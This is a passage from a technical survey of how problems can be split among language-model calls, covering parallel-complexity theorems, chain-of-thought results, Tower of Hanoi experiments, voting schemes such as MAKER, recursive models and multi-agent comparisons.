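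Most experts believe that P contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it. Circuit evaluation is the best candidate for such a problem because it is "P-complete", which means that an efficient procedure can turn any problem in P into a circuit to evaluate. If circuit evaluation had a fast parallel method, so would every other problem in P.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial if it has no such method. They compare an easy Sudoku, in which a solver can fill many blanks independently, with a hard one, in which each blank depends on others. Both might take the same total work, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy one. They hypothesise that many important tasks resemble the hard puzzle, and that models need more sequential computation to get better at them.

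An inherently serial problem can still divide into very small pieces. Evaluating a gate in a circuit means answering a self-contained question, such as what 1 AND 0 is. A controller that copied the right values into each call could evaluate a circuit with a million gates, with each call handling only one gate. Circuits therefore fit the weaker version of the factored cognition hypothesis, which allows chained subquestions, but they have no fast parallel split if the conjecture about P and NC is right.

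Liu, Preechakul and colleagues think mathematical question answering is probably serial too. Solutions to GSM8K's word problems form dependency graphs, and evaluating arithmetic graphs in general is as hard as evaluating circuits. But that result describes the worst case as graphs grow without limit, and three-quarters of the GSM8K test problems need four steps or fewer. They acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

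They also cite experiments in which one long chain of reasoning beat a vote among several shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. Each of the shorter chains attempts the whole problem, so the experiments are evidence for longer reasoning but not against decomposition.

### One long chain can do the same work

There are also theorems about the models themselves. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. The number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do one after another if it answers immediately. It can do more if it writes out steps first, because it reads each step back and passes it through all the layers again.

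Li and colleagues prove that chain of thought removes the limit. If circuits with T gates can solve a problem, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in about T steps of chain of thought. Their construction evaluates one gate per step. Information attached to each position in the text specifies the next gate and where to find its inputs. The transformer looks up the two inputs, computes the gate's output and writes it down for later steps to use.

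They apply this to a general version of the cups problem, in which each move can rearrange all five items. A transformer can solve it with a chain of thought whose length is proportional to the number of moves. Without one, no transformer of the kind they analyse can solve the problem at every length, assuming that fixed-depth circuits can't do everything that logarithmic-depth circuits can, which is also an unproved conjecture. With four items or fewer, the problem is easier and the argument fails.

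Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing among the five items. Providing the partial results as extra training targets, without letting the models write them down and read them back, didn't solve the task either. This suggests that the written steps did more than give the models additional information during training.

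The chain of thought also has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer gains little power when the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and more when it is proportional to the length itself. By the same reasoning, a short, fixed list of subquestions won't be enough for serial problems as they get longer if the model answers each subquestion without written reasoning.

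However, using separate calls does not make new kinds of problems solvable. Zhang and colleagues study a method that splits the input into parallel subtasks, solves each in its own call and merges the results. They point out that a single chain of thought could write the outputs of all these calls one after another, so it can solve anything their method can. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove a similar result for calls that exchange messages. One model can do the work of each call in turn, and the total number of steps grows by at most a constant factor.

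So if the work fits in one context, the theory gives no reason to expect decomposed prompting to solve a problem that a chain of thought can't. On the letter-position task, a single chain followed the same steps as decomposed prompting and did worse. This is consistent with the theorems, which show only that some transformer could carry out the steps without error. They don't show that training produces such a transformer, or that GPT-3 would be equally reliable with both prompts. The theorem by Li and colleagues even allows a different transformer for each input length.

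Zhang and colleagues also prove that dividing the input is more powerful than answering immediately. In their proof, the model decides whether a small branching diagram with two colours occurs inside a larger one. At each branching point, it checks the left and right branches in separate calls, then merges the results. The theorem covers transformers with fixed numerical precision, but the construction uses one whose precision grows with the input. With growing precision, the claim that dividing is strictly more powerful again depends on the conjecture about circuit depth.

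The proof isn't evidence for context isolation, either, because every call receives both complete diagrams and a pointer to the branch it should check. The subtasks are parallel because neither branch needs the other's result.

### Saving time and shortening the context

Separate calls can still make a solution faster or more reliable. The possible saving in time depends on how much the calls have to communicate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues divide an input of length N equally among w calls. They count the total number of steps, the longest chain of steps (a rough measure of waiting time) and the number of messages. Up to constant factors, their methods need:

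| Task | Example | Total steps | Longest chain | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Finding one value in a long list | w | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | Following the ball | N | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop reasoning | Finding the friend of someone's boss (k = 2) | wk | k | k |

In recall, only one call finds the value, so it sends a single message. Splitting the list lets the calls handle a longer input but saves no time, because a transformer reads its whole input at once and can find the value without writing any steps. In state tracking, extra calls save time but need extra messages. In k-hop reasoning, each fact determines which one to look for next, so in the worst case extra calls save no time and still have to communicate. Finding where Lost Gravity was manufactured is a two-hop question.

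Another theorem shows that if the number of messages stays below a fixed limit, regardless of how long the input is or how many calls share it, then a single call could solve the problem in a fixed number of steps. Dividing a task can therefore save more and more time as the task grows only if the calls also exchange more messages.

The model behind these results is simpler than a real language model. In each call, each part of the attention mechanism focuses on exactly one earlier position at a time, and each message is a single token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues split the input, such as a long document, whereas methods like successive prompting split the question and often put the whole text into every call. Their results are a better guide to the resources needed to share a long document among calls than to how well a model will phrase a subquestion.

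A decomposed method may also make fewer mistakes because each call has less text in its context. Zhang and colleagues calculate the average amount of text in the context while the model writes its answers to k parallel subtasks. If the input has C tokens and the answers have r₁ to rₖ, the averages are:

```
one chain:        C + (r₁ + ... + rₖ − 1) / 2
separate calls:   C + [r₁(r₁ − 1) + ... + rₖ(rₖ − 1)] / [2(r₁ + ... + rₖ)]
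```

Their proposition has (r − 1)² instead of r(r − 1), but their derivation gives the formula above. For an input of 1,000 tokens and ten answers of 50 tokens each, the average context is 1,249.5 tokens in one chain and 1,024.5 in separate calls, a reduction of only 18%. If each call also received just a tenth of the input, the average would fall to 124.5. Most of the possible reduction therefore comes from dividing the input, which works only if each subtask needs just its own part.

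The formula doesn't predict accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which longer contexts led to more errors. They expect divide-and-conquer to beat a chain of thought when a task is too hard to answer immediately, contains many parallel subtasks and is prone to mistakes along the way. Multiplying long numbers is a good example. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, separate calls can multiply each of 12 and 34 by each of 56 and 78, and a final call can shift the four products to the right places and add them. Planning and conversations with several rounds of questions are poor candidates because they are mostly sequential.

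In tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the method beat the alternatives on multiplication but not clearly on addition, which is easy enough to answer immediately, according to the theory. The method was also tested on checking whether a summary contradicts its source. With GPT-3.5, accuracy was 64.3% with chain of thought, 64.9% with least-to-most prompting and 75.6% when the sentences were checked separately. With GPT-4, the method beat chain of thought by only 2.9 points.

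For GPT-3.5, the share of faulty summaries that the method caught rose from 31.5% to 72.0%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 91.4% to 77.4%. Checking every sentence gives the model more chances to report a contradiction, so it would probably have caught some of the additional faulty summaries even if the individual checks were no better. Accuracy still rose, so the trade was worthwhile overall.

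### When a long text is worth dividing

Dividing the source text shortens the context the most, but it can also separate facts that belong together. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, put both effects into one equation. Their system cuts a long text into chunks, has a separate call take notes on each one and has a final call combine the notes. The fraction of the ideal score that survives is:

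```
fraction kept = task × aggregator × model
```

The task factor is the fraction of the ideal score that would remain with the best possible notes and method of combining them. The aggregator factor accounts for the further loss when a real model combines perfect notes, and the model factor accounts for the loss from mistakes in the notes. For example, factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 would leave about 65% of the ideal score. The equation is true by definition, but it is useful because it separates out the loss from the task factor, which a better model can't recover.

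The task factor depends on what the notes contain. Suppose we want the second-smallest number in a list, and one chunk is 3, 9, 14 and the other is 5, 7, 20. The answer is 5. If each call returns only its chunk's second-smallest number, the final call receives 9 and 7 and can't find the answer. If each call returns its chunk's two smallest numbers, the final call receives 3, 9, 5 and 7, which include the answer. As with the cups, the notes have to include whatever the other part might make relevant. To find the 500th-smallest number this way, each call would need to return up to 500 numbers.

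Xu and colleagues prove that, once a text is long enough, dividing it beats giving all of it to a single, stronger model. The proof assumes that the single model's loss, defined as minus the logarithm of the fraction kept, grows faster than linearly with the text's length. It also assumes that the loss per chunk, including the loss from combining the notes, stays below a fixed limit. The total loss from dividing the text therefore grows at most linearly, so the single model's loss eventually exceeds it.

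The winning system under the theorem can still perform poorly. Suppose the single model's loss is 0.01T² and the divided system's is 0.1T, where T is the length in thousands of tokens. The losses cross at 10,000 tokens, where both systems keep 37% of the ideal score. If the divided system's loss were 0.5T instead, the losses would cross at 50,000 tokens, where both scores would be practically zero.

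The assumption about the single model can't hold on every task, either. A model that guesses on a question with four options gets 25%, so its average loss need not exceed the logarithm of 4. Xu and colleagues found that most models got worse quickly on long inputs in a retrieval task, but one of the smaller models had already levelled off near chance on a task about numbers. The theorem describes a model reasonably well when it is starting to lose track of a long text, and less well beyond that range.

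Xu and colleagues also found a task that seems hard to divide, in which the model has to identify a character whose name has been hidden in a long script. The clues may be spread over so many scenes that no single chunk contains enough of them. But the task factor can't be measured directly, so they estimate it from how much the results change when they divide the text. A low estimate doesn't show whether the clues are inseparable or whether better instructions for the notes would have preserved them.

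### Questions in ordinary language

For circuits and cups, the problem statement contains everything needed to draw a dependency graph. Nobody has such a graph for most ordinary questions. "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" doesn't mention the dates that would settle it, and what counts as one step depends on what the model already knows. One model might look up when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, which gives a graph with two parallel steps, while another might know the answer immediately. The theorems, by contrast, fix the basic steps in advance.

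The number of rounds in factored decomposition gives the depth of only one graph, and the question may have a shallower one that the model didn't find. Proving a lower limit on depth would require ruling out every shallower graph, and for a question in English it isn't clear what the possible graphs are.

The theorems about growing inputs also don't apply to a single short question. They compare how the work increases as a problem gets longer, so we can't use them to decide whether a question with three or four steps needs a separate call for each step. At that size, the difference between two prompts depends on how reliable the model is at each step.

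Ordinary language can also hide an arrow that a formal problem would show, such as the one that should carry "in the first half" to the last field-goal subquestion. An experimenter could look for hidden arrows by putting parts of the original question back into isolated calls, one at a time, and recording which parts change the subanswers. This would show only roughly what one model needs for one split, but even that would be new for ordinary questions.

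## Long tasks given to one context or split among many

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has an exact dependency graph, which ordinary questions lack. Disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or seven for three disks and 1,048,575 for 20. Researchers have tested recent models on this puzzle both in one long chain of thought and in a series of separate calls, with very different results.

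### The puzzle in a single chain of thought

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had models write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They took 25 samples for each number of disks and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy was close to zero with a few more. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The models failed at about the same number of disks when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle, so finding a method wasn't the main obstacle.

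Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were cutting long answers short rather than reasoning badly. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long. But at ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the solution for 12 disks, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well below 12 disks.

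Shojaee and colleagues have better evidence on this point. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. A model that stopped early to save space would leave a correct but incomplete list. Random sampling doesn't explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with ordinary sampling, but failed at that size when it always chose the most probable token.

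Lawsen also asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. They evidently know the method but make mistakes when they carry it out move by move. Sinha and colleagues interpret the original results in the same way, because the models follow the right plan for many moves before they fail.

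Shorter outputs did not prevent failure in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a fixed number of moves per call, and each call started from the position the last one had reached. In ten trials for each size from three disks to ten, the model still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns with a shared record of the moves, they struggled from four disks on, usually making legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

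### One move per call

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Every prompt also contained the full history of moves. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time when they returned to a position. Su and colleagues ran each puzzle only once per model, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

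The million-step result also comes from one-move calls. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER around gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Each call contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and this procedure:

```
if the previous move did not move disk 1 (the smallest):
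    move disk 1 one peg clockwise
otherwise:
    make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1
```

With two disks, for example, disk 1 goes to the middle peg, disk 2 goes to the last peg, and disk 1 then moves onto disk 2. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and ordinary code copies both into the next call. Several calls vote on each move. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle this way without a wrong move.

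| Experiment | Output of one call | Procedure supplied? | Record of earlier moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | All moves | Tested both ways | All, in the same output | Failure from seven or eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, one model | A fixed number of moves | No | None, only the current position | Failure at around eight disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two models | A fixed number of moves | No | Shared record | Trouble from four disks |
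| Su and colleagues | One move | No | All | Failure earlier than in a single output |
| Meyerson and colleagues | One move and the new position | Yes | Only the previous move | 20 disks solved, with voting |

In all of these experiments, each step depends on the one before, and people decided how to divide the task. The experiments also used different models, and none varied the features in the table one at a time. Still, supplying a procedure wasn't enough to make a single chain of thought succeed, and shorter calls didn't help when the model had to choose the moves itself.

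The combination probably worked because the procedure makes each step a much smaller question. Someone who sees only a position halfway through the puzzle has to work out which move brings the whole stack closer to the third peg, and the answer depends on where all the disks are. Someone who also has the procedure and the previous move needs to consider only the top disk on each peg. Each call is then self-contained, and earlier mistakes can't distract the model because they aren't in the prompt.

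### How voting changes the odds

Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, whereas each step in a single chain tends to get less reliable as the task gets longer. Responses of normal length were wrong roughly once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, a run without voting would have a 60% chance of being error-free with nine disks, 36% with ten and about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ with 20. Isolated calls alone would therefore have taken this model only a little further than the reasoning models got in one chain, and voting accounts for nearly all of the remaining improvement.

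For each move, MAKER samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, there is only one wrong alternative, and the samples are independent. The lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. For a task with s steps:

```
chance that a vote picks the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
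chance of an error-free run               = [1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)]^s
```

For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, the second formula gives:

| Required lead (k) | Error-free run if 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong | Error-free run if 1 in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 35% | less than 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | more than 99.9% | 98.9% |

Even if one answer in ten were wrong, requiring a lead of eight votes would give a 97.6% chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance and used a lead of three. Most steps ended at three votes to none, so the run costs about three times as much as one without voting.

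Voting of this kind requires the task to be in pieces, because two samples of a million-move solution would almost never match. But the pieces don't have to be single moves. Meyerson and colleagues also derive the cost when each call makes m moves:

```
cost ≈ c × s × k / [p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1)]
```

Here c is the cost of generating one move. If p is 0.999, using calls of 1,000 moves each would cost less than twice as much as using calls of one move, because over a third of the 1,000-move calls would be entirely correct and a lead of two votes would be enough. Using calls of 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much. The formula assumes that moves are just as reliable in a long call, which the single-chain results make doubtful. Even so, the argument supports using pieces that a model usually gets right, so making them as small as possible is safe but not necessary.

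Sinha and colleagues had less success combining parallel outputs on their running-total task, where it didn't match the gains from using a larger model. They also found that models were much more accurate at only looking up a number or only adding numbers than at doing both in one step, so splitting the task into smaller steps might have helped.

### When the same mistake keeps coming back

The voting formula assumes that each new sample has an independent chance of being right. That was nearly true for most moves, but on move 10,241 MAKER needed 18 votes. The third peg held several disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top. Some responses read the list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. If more than half of the responses had made the same mistake, more votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win. In the published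 examples, two responses with this wrong move also gave different resulting positions, so their votes were counted separately.

MAKER reduces such repeated errors by discarding any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. About one in ten responses beyond 700 tokens was wrong, a far higher rate than among shorter ones. Long responses were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate, but discarding badly formatted ones cut the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked 10,000 moves twice and found none that failed both times. This was weak evidence that errors would not repeat, because at one error in 1,000 each check would contain only about ten errors.

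*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for what happens to a majority vote as the number of voters grows without limit:

```
accuracy → Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly the voters' errors are correlated, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.999 and ρ = 0.5, about six decisions in a million would still be wrong no matter how many voters there were, and a single wrong decision would spoil a 20-disk run. With ρ = 0.1, the remaining error would be negligible. MAKER uses a different voting rule, but shared errors would limit it too, and questions in ordinary language may well produce more of them than disk moves do.

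### What the million steps are evidence for

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means coming up with a plan, from execution, and say that their experiment tests only execution. They gave the model both the procedure and the definition of a step. The model might have managed without that help, since models most often suggest this same procedure when they aren't given one. But the puzzle is famous, and its solution probably appears many times in the training data.

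The steps ran as a chain, though the puzzle doesn't require one. To move 20 disks, you move the top 19 to the middle peg, move the largest to the last peg, then move the 19 on top of it. Each transfer of 19 disks takes 524,287 moves, but a helper could plan the second transfer without waiting for the first, because the position between them is known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues relied on this when they estimated error rates. They could work out the correct input for any move, so they could send thousands of moves to the model at once.

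The puzzle is also not hard for a model that can write code. The 20-disk run used three votes per move and at least about 250 tokens per vote, for a total of at least about 800 million tokens. The programs that Lawsen collected for 15 disks took under 5,000 tokens, and the same recursive program works for 20. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and use the puzzle as a test of reliability. The result is impressive as a test of reliability, but it is little evidence of whether a model can split a problem that nobody has already solved.

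Their appendix has a small experiment that comes closer. The model had to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. One call proposed two smaller problems and a way to combine their answers, other calls voted on the proposals, and each smaller problem went through the same process, down to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones, well above a single call. Here the model found the split itself, and the two smaller problems were parallel and self-contained. However, a full tree of that depth has at least 32 pieces at the bottom, with several samples for each, so the baseline used far less computation. The model may also have already known how to split up a multiplication, since school textbooks teach methods for it.

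Other puzzles are harder to split into separate parts. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also included larger puzzles that, as Lawsen pointed out, have no solution because the boat held just three people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues kept to solvable cases and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The difficulty came from having few safe choices, not from the number of moves.

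*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models on nine tasks. GPT-5 Pro kept solving problems to the largest sizes, followed by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Models got furthest on tasks like the Tower of Hanoi and failed earlier on ones with dense constraints, such as colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. In a colouring problem, one early choice can rule out options far away, so a short description of the current state may not be enough for the next solver. None of these experiments tested MAKER's method on densely constrained tasks, and it isn't obvious what a single step would be.

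Writing code remains a strong alternative to making more model calls. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on circuit problems of increasing depth. Without tools, both models' performance collapsed on deep circuits, but letting them write and run code greatly reduced the problem. This also divides the labour, because the model finds the method and a separate program executes it, but the program never has to interpret a subquestion.

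### Dependence within one chain of thought

A chain of thought may contain independent parts even if one call produces all of it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) examines which reasoning steps matter. If a few sentences determine everything that follows, a separate solver might need only those sentences, but it would need nearly the whole text if each sentence depends on many earlier ones.

Several tests can measure this, but they measure different things. You can delete a sentence and see whether the answer changes, as the step-removal metric does. You can have the model replace the sentence with a different one and continue from there, which shows whether the original set the direction of the reasoning. Or you can keep the text and block the model's access to one sentence while it writes the next, which tests whether the next sentence depends directly on the blocked one. A sentence such as "Let's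 check the dates instead" might show a large effect in the second test and almost none in the first.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) limits how much reasoning can depend on earlier text, rather than measuring that dependence sentence by sentence. Its training method, Delethink, has the model reason in fixed-size chunks, for example of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, Delethink replaces the context with a fresh prompt that carries over only a short piece of that chunk, such as its last few tokens. The model learns through reinforcement learning to put the information needed later into that piece.

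The main attraction is the cost. The computation for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier text, grows with the square of the context length. Reasoning for 96,000 tokens in one context therefore takes about 12 times as much of it as reasoning in 12 chunks of 8,000:

```
one context:   96² = 9,216
12 chunks:     12 × 8² = 768
```

The carried-over text plays the same role as the ball's position in the cups puzzle. Each chunk depends on the one before it, and a later chunk is self-contained only if the model has written down everything that matters. People set the chunk length, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation, but the model determines what is carried across it. You could measure how much the chunks depend on each other by shortening the carried-over text until accuracy drops. The shortest length that preserves accuracy would be an upper limit on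 how much the model needs after training, and a model that hasn't been trained to write such notes might need far more.

*Multiverse* (2025) looks for parts of a chain of thought that could run at the same time. Its instructions for preparing reasoning data mark out parallel blocks, each with a goal and several paths, which can contain further parallel blocks. Each path must be rewritten as a "logically self-contained paragraph" without linking words such as "first" or "next".

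This rewriting makes it hard to say how parallel the original reasoning was. Removing "next" from a sentence doesn't remove its dependence on the sentence before. If the rewriter has to add a missing fact so that a path makes sense alone, the original path wasn't self-contained. A stricter test would generate each path in a separate call without access to the others, and check whether it reaches the same result as in the original chain. The share of text that passes would be a better measure of parallel reasoning than the share marked as parallel.

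### Calls that make further calls

MAKER's controller runs a fixed sequence of calls, while recursive systems let the model decide when to start another call, as in Ought's tree of workspaces. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses recursion to handle very long inputs. According to *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026), the model explores the document with a program, reading fragments, starting new calls for subquestions, and adding their answers to a growing record. On OOLONG, a benchmark of long texts, this method still did well at one million tokens, while models that took in the whole text at once got much worse.

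Here the model finds the split itself, which makes this result more relevant to the factored cognition hypothesis than the Tower of Hanoi result. The subquestions can be parallel, when several calls examine different passages, or chained, when one answer determines where to look next. But unlike a model that reads the whole text, this one can both search the document with code and hand parts of the work to other calls. As in the open-domain experiments, separating the effects of searching and delegating requires a comparison with a single model that can search but makes no further calls.

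*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter form of recursion, in which the model can open a new context for a subproblem, solve it there, and return only the answer. The contexts form a stack, and the model has access only to the top one. For a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first context would contain the plan to move 19 disks, then the largest, then the 19 again. Moving the first 19 would open a new context with the same plan for 18 disks, and so on. Each context would need only a few lines, and at most about 20 would be open at once, though the total number of moves stays the same.

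This design deletes the work on a subproblem once it is finished, whereas a chain of thought keeps all of that work in context. Deleting it protects later reasoning from clutter and old mistakes, but the parent can't go back and see how the answer was reached, so a wrong or incomplete answer is harder to repair. The subproblems also have to be self-contained, and training has to teach the model to write them that way. The 2023 model in the factored decomposition experiments sometimes failed to write self-contained ones.

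### Several agents with the same budget

Developers now often divide work among agents, which are models that can take actions and exchange messages over many steps. Groups of agents usually have the advantage of extra computation, as decomposed prompts often do. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a single agent and a group the same number of reasoning tokens. Across several model families, the single agent consistently matched or outperformed the groups on questions that require several facts.

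The explanation offered is a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If an agent answers from messages that other agents wrote about the original text, then:

```
information in the messages about the answer
    ≤ information in the original text about the answer
```

The inequality means that a summary can lose relevant information but can't add any. The missing "in the first half" in the field-goal example is such a loss. The inequality doesn't prove that a single agent will do better, though, because it concerns how much information is present, not how well a model uses it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* accepts that multi-agent systems can do better when a long or noisy context makes a single agent less reliable, or when they get extra computation that nobody counts. The inequality also matters less if the agent that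 gives the final answer can see the original text as well as the messages.

Multi-hop questions are a difficult case for dividing work, because one part often depends on the answer to another and the whole problem usually fits into one context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents in a group work independently, follow a central coordinator, exchange messages with each other, or combine these approaches. The experiments cover 260 configurations and hold the tools, prompts and computation constant.

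The main finding is that a group of agents helps when its form of coordination suits the structure of the task and does harm when it doesn't. One would expect this from dependency graphs, since chained steps leave extra agents waiting for each other's results. The 260 configurations average fewer than nine per pairing of benchmark and system type, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any single pairing. The researchers chose the form of coordination in advance, so a poor result for one form doesn't rule out a better division of the same task.

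Besides affecting accuracy, adding agents can increase total token use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as groups of agents developed applications. The average per agent fell as the group grew to about eight, then rose again, while the total kept increasing. Dividing a fixed amount of work perfectly among the agents would have left the total unchanged, so the increase suggests that they used some tokens on coordination or duplicated work, even at the group size where the average was lowest.
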